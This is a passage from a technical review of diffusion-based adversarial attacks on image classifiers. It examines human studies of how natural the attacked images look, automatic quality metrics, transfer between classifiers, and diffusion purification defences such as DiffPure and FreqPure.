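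The survey also mixes the first two meanings of stealthiness, because participants could compare the attacked images with the original but did not know which image was the original. A grainy picture is easier to reject beside a clean copy than alone. The Diff-PGD image may also have benefited from being shown beside a visibly worse one.

Xue and colleagues don't say which of Diff-PGD's two outputs they showed, but it was presumably the denoised one, which ε does not bound. The survey is modest evidence that Diff-PGD images look more realistic than PGD images at a large nominal budget, but it doesn't show that people mistake them for unaltered photographs.

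### Ratings from 346 people

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested that stronger claim for other attacks. It presents a procedure for online studies of unrestricted adversarial examples, in which participants see one picture at a time and rate it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They may never see the original of an attacked picture, so the study measures stealthiness in the second sense.

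The study uses a definition with three conditions. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier must give it a different one, and the average ratings of altered and original images must differ by no more than a tolerance Δ. Altered images are compared with the original photographs rather than with an ideal of photographic quality, which matters for ImageNet because its older pictures often have low resolution or odd lighting that people could mistake for editing.

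Participants first took a colour-vision test and a comprehension check, which required them to identify the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 50 real photographs, 50 adversarial images from one attack, and six attention checks. Three of the attention checks were obviously corrupted pictures, and the other three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more attention checks was excluded.

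The researchers tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of a whole picture, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and NCF uses realistic colours for different kinds of object. The diffusion-based attacks were DiffAttack and ACA, which edit a noisy code recovered from a photograph, and AdvPP, from Zhang, Zhang and Wischik. AdvPP draws images from a product of two distributions:

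p(image) ∝ p_victim(image | target label) · p_distance(image | original)

The classifier's loss determines AdvPP's first factor, which is higher for images the classifier mislabels. A generative model provides the second, which is higher for images with the same content as the original. ScoreAdv's search has a similar form, but AdvPP's second factor depends on the particular photograph as well as its class.

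All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and started from the same 2,966 photographs. The researchers had selected these by hand, excluding any with watermarks, filters or more than one labelled object. In the table, the gap is the mean rating of real photographs minus that of adversarial images.

| Attack | Participants | Success rate | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, real | Gap |
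|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

People could tell every attack's images from real photographs. The diffusion-based attacks did somewhat better as a group, but SemAdv, the simplest method, had a smaller gap from real photographs than DiffAttack. AdvPP's images looked the most natural, but it fooled the classifier on only about 241 of the 2,966 photographs. Its rating comes from that small and probably unrepresentative selection, while NCF's comes from about 2,735 pictures. The study used the same starting photographs and classifier for every attack, but the success rates and the pictures people saw differed.

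The ratings of real photographs also varied with the attack. They averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four experiments, but only 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment and 0.72 in the ACA one. Participants in those two experiments also spent more than eight seconds on each picture, compared with about six in the others. When the altered images were harder to spot, people apparently became more suspicious of all the pictures, including the real ones. The gap between the real and adversarial ratings is therefore a better measure than the adversarial rating alone.

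Fazlija and colleagues also report that, among the diffusion-based attacks, DiffAttack mostly changed edges in the background, often leaving unrealistically smooth textures or damaged lettering. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed parts of the background. ACA produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object. Participants were not asked to label that object, so the survey's first condition, that people would still give the image its original label, remains untested.

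### How equivalence testing works

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two averages are equal. A small p-value is evidence against that assumption, but a large one is not evidence for it, because a study with few participants can miss a real difference. Researchers who want to show that adversarial images look as real as photographs therefore need a test that starts by assuming the averages differ.

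An equivalence test assumes that the averages differ by at least a chosen margin and asks whether the data rule this out. With a margin of 0.2, let d be the gap in ratings and s its standard error. The test uses two quantities:

t₁ = (d + 0.2) / s  and  t₂ = (0.2 − d) / s

One test rules out that the adversarial images look more real than photographs by 0.2 or more, and the other rules out that they look less real by that much. In a large study, both test statistics must exceed about 1.64 to establish equivalence at the 5% level.

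If the gap and the standard error are both 0.05, t₁ is 5 and t₂ is 3, so the images pass. If the standard error is 0.15 instead, t₁ is 1.67 and t₂ is 1, so they fail. The gap is the same, but the study is too imprecise to rule out a larger one. A failed equivalence test therefore does not by itself show that people can see a difference.

All six attacks failed the second part of the test, with p-values of 1.000. Fazlija and colleagues treat these failures as significant evidence that people see a difference. That conclusion is right, but it requires a one-sided test in the opposite direction, whose p-value is one minus the reported value. A reported 1.000 therefore means that the p-value for the hypothesis "the gap is larger than 0.2" is below 0.001. Even for AdvPP, the reported figures imply that the gap exceeds the margin by at least about seven standard errors.

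The researchers based the margin on the first three experiments. For each experiment, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups. The widest range was from 0.75 to 1.11, or a little under 0.2 on either side of the mean. Each experiment had only 61 to 74 participants, so the groups overlapped heavily and varied less than separate groups would have. The margin reflects random variation between groups, not a judgement about how large a difference matters in practice.

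These objections do not affect the main result. Every gap is larger than 1, so every attack would still have failed with a margin of one point.

A seventh study had the same result. It used GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that builds images against several classifiers at once and searches for the smallest change that works. Only 108 images fooled the robust ResNet-50, a success rate of 3.6%. Fifty people rated these images −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for real photographs. The p-value was 0.99985, so the p-value for a gap larger than 0.2 is about 0.00015.

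### GPT-4o as a detector

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 vision-language model, could be a cheaper screen. They showed it one image at a time and asked it for a rating from −2 to +2, using instructions based on those for the human participants. Rating all 2,966 photographs would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o gave 95.8% of real photographs a positive rating. The shares of adversarial images that it rated as modified were:

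| Attack | Rated as modified by GPT-4o | Gap in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | 2.39 |
| SemAdv | 89.1% | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 2.59 |
| NCF | 94.7% | 2.72 |

GPT-4o ranks the attacks in almost the same order as people do, with only DiffAttack and SemAdv reversed. The ratings themselves agree less well. GPT-4o gave AdvPP images an average rating of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people put them on the "modified" side. GPT-4o may therefore help researchers compare attacks before they pay for a human study, but a "real" rating from it is not evidence that people would be fooled.

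GPT-4o would raise many false alarms as a security detector. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images come from DiffAttack and the rest are ordinary photographs. If GPT-4o flagged every image it didn't rate positively, it would catch about 89 of the attacked images, but it would also flag about 417 ordinary ones, assuming they resemble those in the test. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Newer models and detectors built specifically for adversarial images may do better. An attacker who knows which detector is in use could also try to fool it along with the classifier.

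### Automatic metrics that disagree with people

Fazlija and colleagues also scored the six attacks with eight automatic measures. Several compared sets of images using features from DINOv2, a more recent vision network than the Inception-v3 used in standard FID. For each measure, the best attack received five points and the worst none. The totals were 31 for NCF, 21 each for SemAdv and DiffAttack, 19 for cAdv, 17 for AdvPP and 11 for ACA.

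NCF, which people found easiest to spot, came first on points by a wide margin, while AdvPP and ACA, which people found hardest to spot, came last. The rank correlation between the points and the human order in the table of ratings is about −0.75. With only six attacks, even a correlation this strong could be due to chance, but we can't simply assume that a good total means a natural-looking image.

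Part of the reversal may come from differences in sample size. The attacks produced very different numbers of images, and the Fréchet distance between two sets tends to be larger when one set is small.

| Attack | Successful images (approximate) | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 |
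| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.074 |
| SemAdv | 421 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 |

NCF had the most images and the lowest distance, while SemAdv and AdvPP had the fewest images and the highest distances. AdvPP's 241 images also show a smaller range of objects than the full set of photographs, so even their unaltered originals would have scored badly. The kernel distance, which is related to the KID, whose usual estimate avoids the sample-size bias, ranks SemAdv and AdvPP first. Its ranking is nearly unrelated to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.2, but is not the reverse of it. A fairer test would use equal numbers of images and compare each set with its own originals.

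The researchers also tested 15 measures that compare each image with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ, a neural network for judging image quality, agreed best with people. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. PSNR did best for NCF, with a correlation of only 0.15, and SSIM did worst for SemAdv, with 0.07.

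These low correlations have at least two possible explanations besides bad metrics. First, the metrics compare an image with its original, but participants judged each image on its own. A naturally recoloured wall may look real even though it is far from the original by any such formula. Second, many images had few ratings, with an average of 1.7 per rated NCF image and 2.2 per rated DiffAttack image, so the human averages are noisy, which lowers the correlations. Noise cannot explain everything, because TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10 for AdvPP images, which had about ten ratings each.

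### Would a weaker classifier allow subtler attacks?

The main limitation of the SCOOTER results is that the classifier was adversarially trained. This makes it resistant to small pixel changes, so an attacker may need larger ones. Fazlija and colleagues chose it as a more demanding test, and suggest it may explain why some attacks looked worse than in their original papers. DiffAttack's success rate against this classifier was 45%, compared with over 90% against an ordinary ResNet-50 in other tests.

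A robust classifier could affect the images participants saw even when an attack runs for a fixed number of rounds. Its gradients tend to follow the shapes of objects, so the attack may alter those shapes more. Participants also saw only images that fooled the classifier, which were probably the ones that had changed the most.

To check whether stealthiness depends on the classifier, the researchers tested the finished images on four ordinary networks. Images that fooled more of these networks were neither clearly easier nor clearly harder for people to spot. This test is inconclusive because all the images had been made for the robust network. A conclusive test would need new images made for an ordinary classifier, with as small a change as possible.

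The study also made participants unusually alert. The instructions described typical signs of editing, a leaderboard rewarded correct answers, and the comprehension check excluded people who were bad at spotting edits. The check seems to have mattered little, since the average rating of cAdv images rose only from −1.67 to −1.65 when the researchers included seven cAdv participants who had got only four of the six pairs right. But someone scrolling past pictures without a warning would probably notice less than any of these participants.

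SCOOTER's results give good reason to doubt claims that diffusion-based attacks are imperceptible. They do not contradict the Diff-PGD survey, because SCOOTER tested neither PGD nor Diff-PGD, and the survey asked only which of two attacks looked more realistic.

### The Latent Transfer Attack user study

In a smaller study from March 2026, Shaar and colleagues used images made to fool ordinary classifiers. They showed eight people 50 clean photographs and 50 images from each of four attacks, one at a time in random order, and asked whether each was original or modified. The quality scores in the table are for attacks on ResNet-50, but the researchers do not specify which classifier they used for the user study images.

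| Images | Judged original | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% | – | – | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.3 dB | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 25.9 dB | 0.718 | 0.323 | 95.8 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.3 dB | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 26.9 dB | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 |

GI-FGSM and P2FA change pixels directly. Of the four attacks, P2FA had the best PSNR and SSIM, but people spotted its images most often. DiffAttack's average squared change was more than twice P2FA's, yet people accepted its images as original about five times as often.

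FID, by contrast, ranked the attacks in the same order as people did. Each attack had altered the same 1,000 photographs, whereas the SCOOTER comparison used unequal sets. Four attacks are too few to show that FID generally agrees with people, but the result suggests that unequal sets could explain part of FID's poor performance in SCOOTER.

DiffAttack's 57% should be compared with the 91.5% for clean photographs. Comparing it with 50%, which Shaar and colleagues describe as the chance level, could make DiffAttack seem practically undetectable. If half the pictures had been clean and half had come from DiffAttack, these participants would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 90% for P2FA.

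DiffAttack did better here than in SCOOTER, where its images averaged −1.39 on a scale whose lowest score is −2. The ordinary classifiers may have allowed subtler changes. It may also have helped that these participants saw DiffAttack's images among obviously grainy ones, while SCOOTER's participants saw only one attack each. With eight participants, individual differences could also matter, and Shaar and colleagues call the study a directional signal, not a definitive evaluation.

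The result for LTA is the most relevant to smooth perturbations because its changes are low-frequency. People noticed them as often as GI-FGSM's grain, but LTA's average squared change was about 2.3 times as large, which may have cancelled any advantage of smoothness. Separating the effects of smoothness and size would require a comparison at equal PSNR.

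## Whether natural-looking perturbations survive purification and transfer

Purification can test how natural perturbations are without human judges or an image-quality metric. If the purifying diffusion model removes whatever was rare in its training photographs, it should remove off-manifold noise and keep on-manifold changes. An attack's success rate after purification would then indicate how natural its perturbations are, at least relative to that model's training data.

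### DiffPure

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses SDEdit as a defence by giving the classifier a denoised version of each incoming image. The purifier needs no adversarial examples for training, and the classifier does not need to be modified.

Amerehi and Healy (2025) followed this procedure on ImageNet in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, adding noise up to about step 150 of 1,000. On the linear schedule, that noise has a standard deviation of about 66 brightness levels relative to the picture, four times the size of a 16-level perturbation. Their pixel attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 1.2%, and purification restored it to 64.3%. But it also reduced accuracy on unattacked photographs from 76.7% to 70.1%, because the denoiser redraws some detail the classifier relies on.

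Researchers need to purify unattacked photographs too, or they may count the purifier's mistakes as successful attacks. Even with that control, survival is only indirect evidence of naturalness. A perturbation may survive because it is large, or because the attacker optimised it against the same denoiser and found changes that the denoiser doesn't remove, whether or not they resemble anything in a photograph.

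### The 2023 purification test

Xue and colleagues made adversarial images against ResNet-50, purified them, and tested them on five classifiers. For Diff-PGD, they tested both outputs, the norm-bounded xⁿ and the denoised x₀ⁿ. The table shows the success rates at a budget of 16/255.

| Classifier after the purifier | PGD | Diff-PGD, xⁿ | Diff-PGD, x₀ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the one attacked) | 35% | 88% | 72% |
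| ResNet-101 | 18% | 38% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 26% | 36% | 37% |
| WRN-50 | 20% | 32% | 36% |
| WRN-101 | 17% | 28% | 36% |

WRN stands for wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels in each layer. In the last four rows, an image counts as a success only if its perturbation survives purification and transfers to a classifier the attacker did not use.

Both Diff-PGD outputs did better than PGD on every classifier. Xue and colleagues argue that this is because a diffusion purifier can remove PGD's out-of-distribution noise, while Diff-PGD's in-distribution changes are more robust.

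The table has no row for purified, unattacked photographs, so it is unclear how much of PGD's 35% comes from the attack. Amerehi and Healy's ResNet-50 mislabelled 27% of unattacked photographs after purification at about the same depth, step 100. If the error rate without an attack was similar here, PGD kept almost none of its effect. But PGD's rates on three of the other classifiers are at or below 20%, which suggests that Xue and colleagues used easier photographs or left out those the classifiers already got wrong.

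### Adaptation to the denoiser

Diff-PGD computes its loss on a denoised copy of xⁿ, so purifying xⁿ produces an image close to the one the attack optimized to fool the classifier. PGD computes its loss without denoising. An attack designed to defeat DiffPure would work much like Diff-PGD, so xⁿ should have a high success rate against it even if the perturbation looks nothing like a photograph.

Xue and colleagues tried to reduce this advantage by making the purifier stronger than the denoiser in the attack. The attack used noise up to about step 40, or 18 brightness levels, and the purifier used noise up to about step 100, or 43 levels. However, both were SDEdit on the same 50-step schedule, and a change that survives a shallow pass through one denoiser is likely to resist a deeper pass to some degree.

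The ResNet-50 results support adaptation as at least part of the explanation. The noisier xⁿ succeeded 88% of the time and x₀ⁿ 72%, whereas x₀ⁿ should have survived better if natural appearance were what mattered. The denoised output, x₀ⁿ, goes through a denoiser twice before classification, once at the end of the attack and once in the purifier, but the attack's loss accounted for only one pass.

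Despite this extra pass, x₀ⁿ still had twice PGD's success rate, so some of its changes are hard for the denoiser to remove. The order of the two outputs also reverses on WRN-101, with 36% for x₀ⁿ and 28% for xⁿ. This fits the account of Xue and colleagues better, since the more natural-looking image does better on an unfamiliar classifier.

The reversal is weaker evidence than the ResNet-50 gap. If each rate comes from 250 images, as in the main experiment, the 8-point difference on WRN-101 is about twice its standard error, while the 16-point difference on ResNet-50 is four to five times its standard error. The second denoising pass alone could also cause the reversal, because it removes more detail and so leads to more ordinary mistakes.

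Purifying the same images with an unrelated denoiser would separate the two explanations. The denoiser could have a different architecture and training photographs, or not be a diffusion model. If Diff-PGD's perturbations survive because they resemble natural image content, both outputs should keep most of their lead over PGD, and x₀ⁿ should do at least as well as xⁿ. If they survive because the attack adapted to one denoiser, the lead should shrink. The experiment would also need unattacked photographs put through one and two denoising passes, and PGD images at the same measured distance from the originals as the Diff-PGD images.

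### An attack that never used the purifier

The closest match to this experiment is the 2026 test of Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) by Shaar and colleagues. LTA runs no denoising steps, so it could not adapt to DiffPure. All images in the table target ResNet-50. The second column is the average success on nine undefended classifiers, including ResNet-50, and the fourth is the third divided by the second.

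| Attack | No defence | With DiffPure | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 89.9% | 63.9% | 71% |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 35.5% | 69% |
| ILPD | 74.4% | 29.4% | 40% |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 15.9% | 30% |
| P2FA | 83.4% | 21.9% | 26% |

LTA and DiffAttack, which both use Stable Diffusion, kept about 70% of their success. The pixel-based attacks, including three that the table leaves out, kept 40% or less. These percentages are approximate, because the classifier used with DiffPure may be easier or harder to fool than the average of the nine, and each success rate includes some ordinary classification errors. The difference is still large, and adaptation to DiffPure cannot explain it for LTA.

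LTA also did best against two purifiers that use no diffusion model. A denoiser trained to restore a classifier's internal features let through 91.3% of LTA's images, compared with 77.4% for the best pixel-based attack. For a purifier trained to match an image's deep features to those of the clean version, the rates were 77.3% and 57.7%. LTA's perturbations therefore resist several kinds of purification, which supports the view that the type of perturbation affects whether it survives.

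However, looking natural to people does not explain the result. Participants in the user study accepted DiffAttack's images as original three times as often as LTA's, yet the two attacks kept almost the same share of their success. Both also change the picture more than the pixel-based attacks do, which could explain some of their resistance. The size of the change does not explain all the differences, though. ANDA, another pixel-based attack, changed its images slightly less than P2FA but kept 38% of its success, compared with P2FA's 26%.

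Shaar and colleagues attribute LTA's resistance to perturbations that are mostly low-frequency and follow the structure of the picture. Amerehi and Healy's results suggest that low frequency alone is not enough. In their example, the perturbations for ResNet-50 were mainly high-frequency, while those for ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, two transformer-based classifiers, had mostly middle and low frequencies. Purification worked at least as well on the smoother ones:

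| Classifier | Accuracy under the pixel attack | Attacked, then purified | Unattacked, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.2% | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Swin-B | 0.1% | 77.3% | 78.8% |

After purification, the attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 6 percentage points and the other two models' by only about 1.5. The attacks heavily penalised any change to the image, and the researchers magnified the perturbations 20 times to make them visible. The denoiser's own changes to the image may have masked any part of these faint perturbations that it did not remove. LTA's perturbations are both smooth and large, and these experiments do not show which property matters more.

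### Explanations of transfer

Xue and colleagues also tested Diff-PGD's transfer without a purifier. Diff-PGD images made against ResNet-50 fooled the other four classifiers in the purification table more often than PGD images did, for both xⁿ and x₀ⁿ and at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The paper gives these results only as charts. This is a fairly easy test because all four classifiers belong to the same family as ResNet-50. GI-FGSM images made against ResNet-50, for example, fooled ResNet-152 65.0% of the time but ViT-B/16 only 15.7% of the time.

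Against two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, xⁿ did much better than both PGD and x₀ⁿ. The noisier image again had the advantage, probably because the final denoising pass removes some of the perturbation that these more resistant classifiers still respond to.

Xue and colleagues offer an untested intuition for why attacks in "semantic space" transfer better. Different classifiers all need to recognise features such as fur and wheels, so changing those features should affect many classifiers, while pixel noise may exploit the quirks of one network. Alternatively, the perturbations may transfer better because they are smoother, or because they are larger.

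Shaar and colleagues tested eight versions of LTA with different components, and the versions that made larger changes to images nearly always transferred better. The typical change sizes below are calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratios.

| LTA version | Typical change per value | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing, no smoothing | 28 levels | 98.1% |
| Neither | 26 levels | 96.8% |
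| Random resizing and smoothing | 20 levels | 90.3% |
| Smoothing, no random resizing | 18 levels | 82.0% |

These results are also evidence against low frequency being the main cause of transfer. If smoothness drove transfer, smoothing the perturbation should have raised average success, but success fell from 96.8% to 82.0%. But smoothing also halved the total squared change, so the smaller perturbation could have masked a benefit from smoothness.

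Perturbation size does not reliably predict success across different attacks. DiffAttack typically changes a value by about 17 levels and had an average success rate of 51.1%, while P2FA reached 83.4% with changes of about 11 levels. Size also seems unlikely to explain why xⁿ transfers better than PGD, since both have the same limit of 16 levels per value. It could still explain why x₀ⁿ transfers better, since x₀ⁿ has no such limit.

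The best evidence that smoothness or shared features help attacks transfer is LTA's success against transformers, which process images very differently from convolutional networks. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled four transformer-based classifiers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the next-best attack. On the four other convolutional classifiers, P2FA did slightly better than LTA. Shaar and colleagues think smooth, coherent changes affect features that both types of network use, whereas pixel-based attacks overfit to convolutional ones. This is plausible, although Krishnamachari and colleagues found a vision transformer more sensitive to middle and high frequencies than to low ones. Using an image generator is also not enough to ensure strong transfer to transformers, as DiffAttack's images fooled ViT-B/16 only 29.4% of the time.

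If natural-looking changes transfer better because they alter shared features, the most convincing images should tend to fool the most classifiers. Fazlija and colleagues tested this in SCOOTER, their study of human ratings. They gave each adversarial image to four ordinary classifiers, counted how many it fooled, and compared the count with the image's average rating. The rank correlations for the six attacks ranged from −0.16 to 0.08, where 1 would mean the most real-looking images always fooled the most classifiers.

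The most negative correlation, for DiffAttack, was statistically distinguishable from zero but accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in ranks. Some of the other correlations had little chance of showing a relationship. For SemAdv, 92% of the rated images fooled none of the four classifiers, so the counts hardly varied. Having few ratings per image also weakens these correlations.

Comparing whole attacks does not support the idea that more natural-looking images fool classifiers more often, either. AdvPP's images looked the most natural, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still labelled 85.5% of them correctly. It labelled only 26.6% of ACA's less natural-looking images correctly, though ACA may have altered some of the objects themselves.

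SCOOTER measured only how natural images look to people. Its results make human-visible naturalness an unlikely cause of better transfer, but they don't show whether images that are natural according to a diffusion model transfer better. Of the three explanations, perturbation size has the clearest support within a single attack, while differences between attacks depend heavily on how each one optimises its images. None of these studies compares smooth and grainy perturbations of equal size, which a direct test of frequency would require.

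### Purification defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent purifiers try to remove the perturbation while losing less of the picture. FreqPure, the method of Pei and colleagues, relies on their finding that adversarial perturbations damage a picture's low frequencies least. At each denoising step, it takes the current estimate of the clean image and splits it into waves. For low frequencies, it replaces the estimate's amplitudes with those of the incoming image:

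Â = H · A_input + (1 − H) · A_estimate

H is 1 below a chosen frequency and 0 above it. The phases, which carry much of the structure, are constrained more loosely. The estimate's low-frequency phase may differ from the input's by at most a fixed amount δ. If δ is 0.2 radians and the input's phase is 1.0, an estimate of 1.5 becomes 1.2. The diffusion model can then redraw the fine detail, guided by the broad shapes and shading.

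Pei and colleagues compared FreqPure with other defences on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a perturbation budget of 8/255. One of the other defences was a purifier from Bai and colleagues that guides denoising with a contrastive loss. The table gives the accuracy that remained under each test.

| Defence | No attack | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 81.5% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
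| Contrastive guidance | 91.4% | 85.5% | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| FreqPure | 92.2% | 89.1% | 77.4% | 59.4% |
| Adversarial training | 88.5% | – | 63.4% | 65.9% |

The PGD test for the purifiers accounts for the purification step and averages over its random noise. The contrastive guidance result comes from an attack with half the usual number of rounds, so a full-length attack might lower it further.

A purifier's measured accuracy can vary widely with the attack used to test it. DiffPure's accuracy is 81.5% under BPDA, which approximates the gradient crudely, and 56.8% under PGD. Since an attacker can choose the method that works best, the lowest number in each row matters most. By that standard, adversarial training leads with 63.4%, followed by FreqPure with 59.4%. Under AutoAttack alone, FreqPure would appear to be 14 points ahead.

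FreqPure beats DiffPure by only 2.6 percentage points under PGD, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points because the researchers tested 512 images. They tested FreqPure's components separately only under AutoAttack, where removing both reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 71.7%, so it is unclear how much the frequency rules help against PGD, the stronger attack.

Purification looks better on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, FreqPure kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison kept 39.1%. However, the ImageNet attacks ran for only 20 rounds, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's results in the same test show how hard it is to choose a depth:

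| Noise depth in DiffPure | No attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Step 200 of 1,000 | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Step 300 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Step 400 | 61.7% | 41.7% |

More noise removes more of the attack up to a point, after which the loss of picture detail costs more than the cleaning gains.

Re-evaluations with more complete gradients have repeatedly lowered the reported robustness of purification. DiffPure's fell from 71.3% to 45.8% on CIFAR-10. LTA's images also fooled a classifier protected by DiffPure, even though the attack used no information about the purifier. Images made against VGG-16 succeeded 88.1% of the time, but this required a typical change of 29 levels.

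Smooth perturbations may be a particular problem for FreqPure because it copies low-frequency content from the input image. A perturbation that consists mainly of broad shading could pass through largely intact. Pei and colleagues tested FreqPure against AutoAttack, PGD and BPDA, but not against LTA or diffusion-guided attacks.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that purification defences are hard to evaluate because accurate gradients through a purifier are still difficult and slow to compute, for their method as well as earlier ones. The published accuracies are best read as upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.
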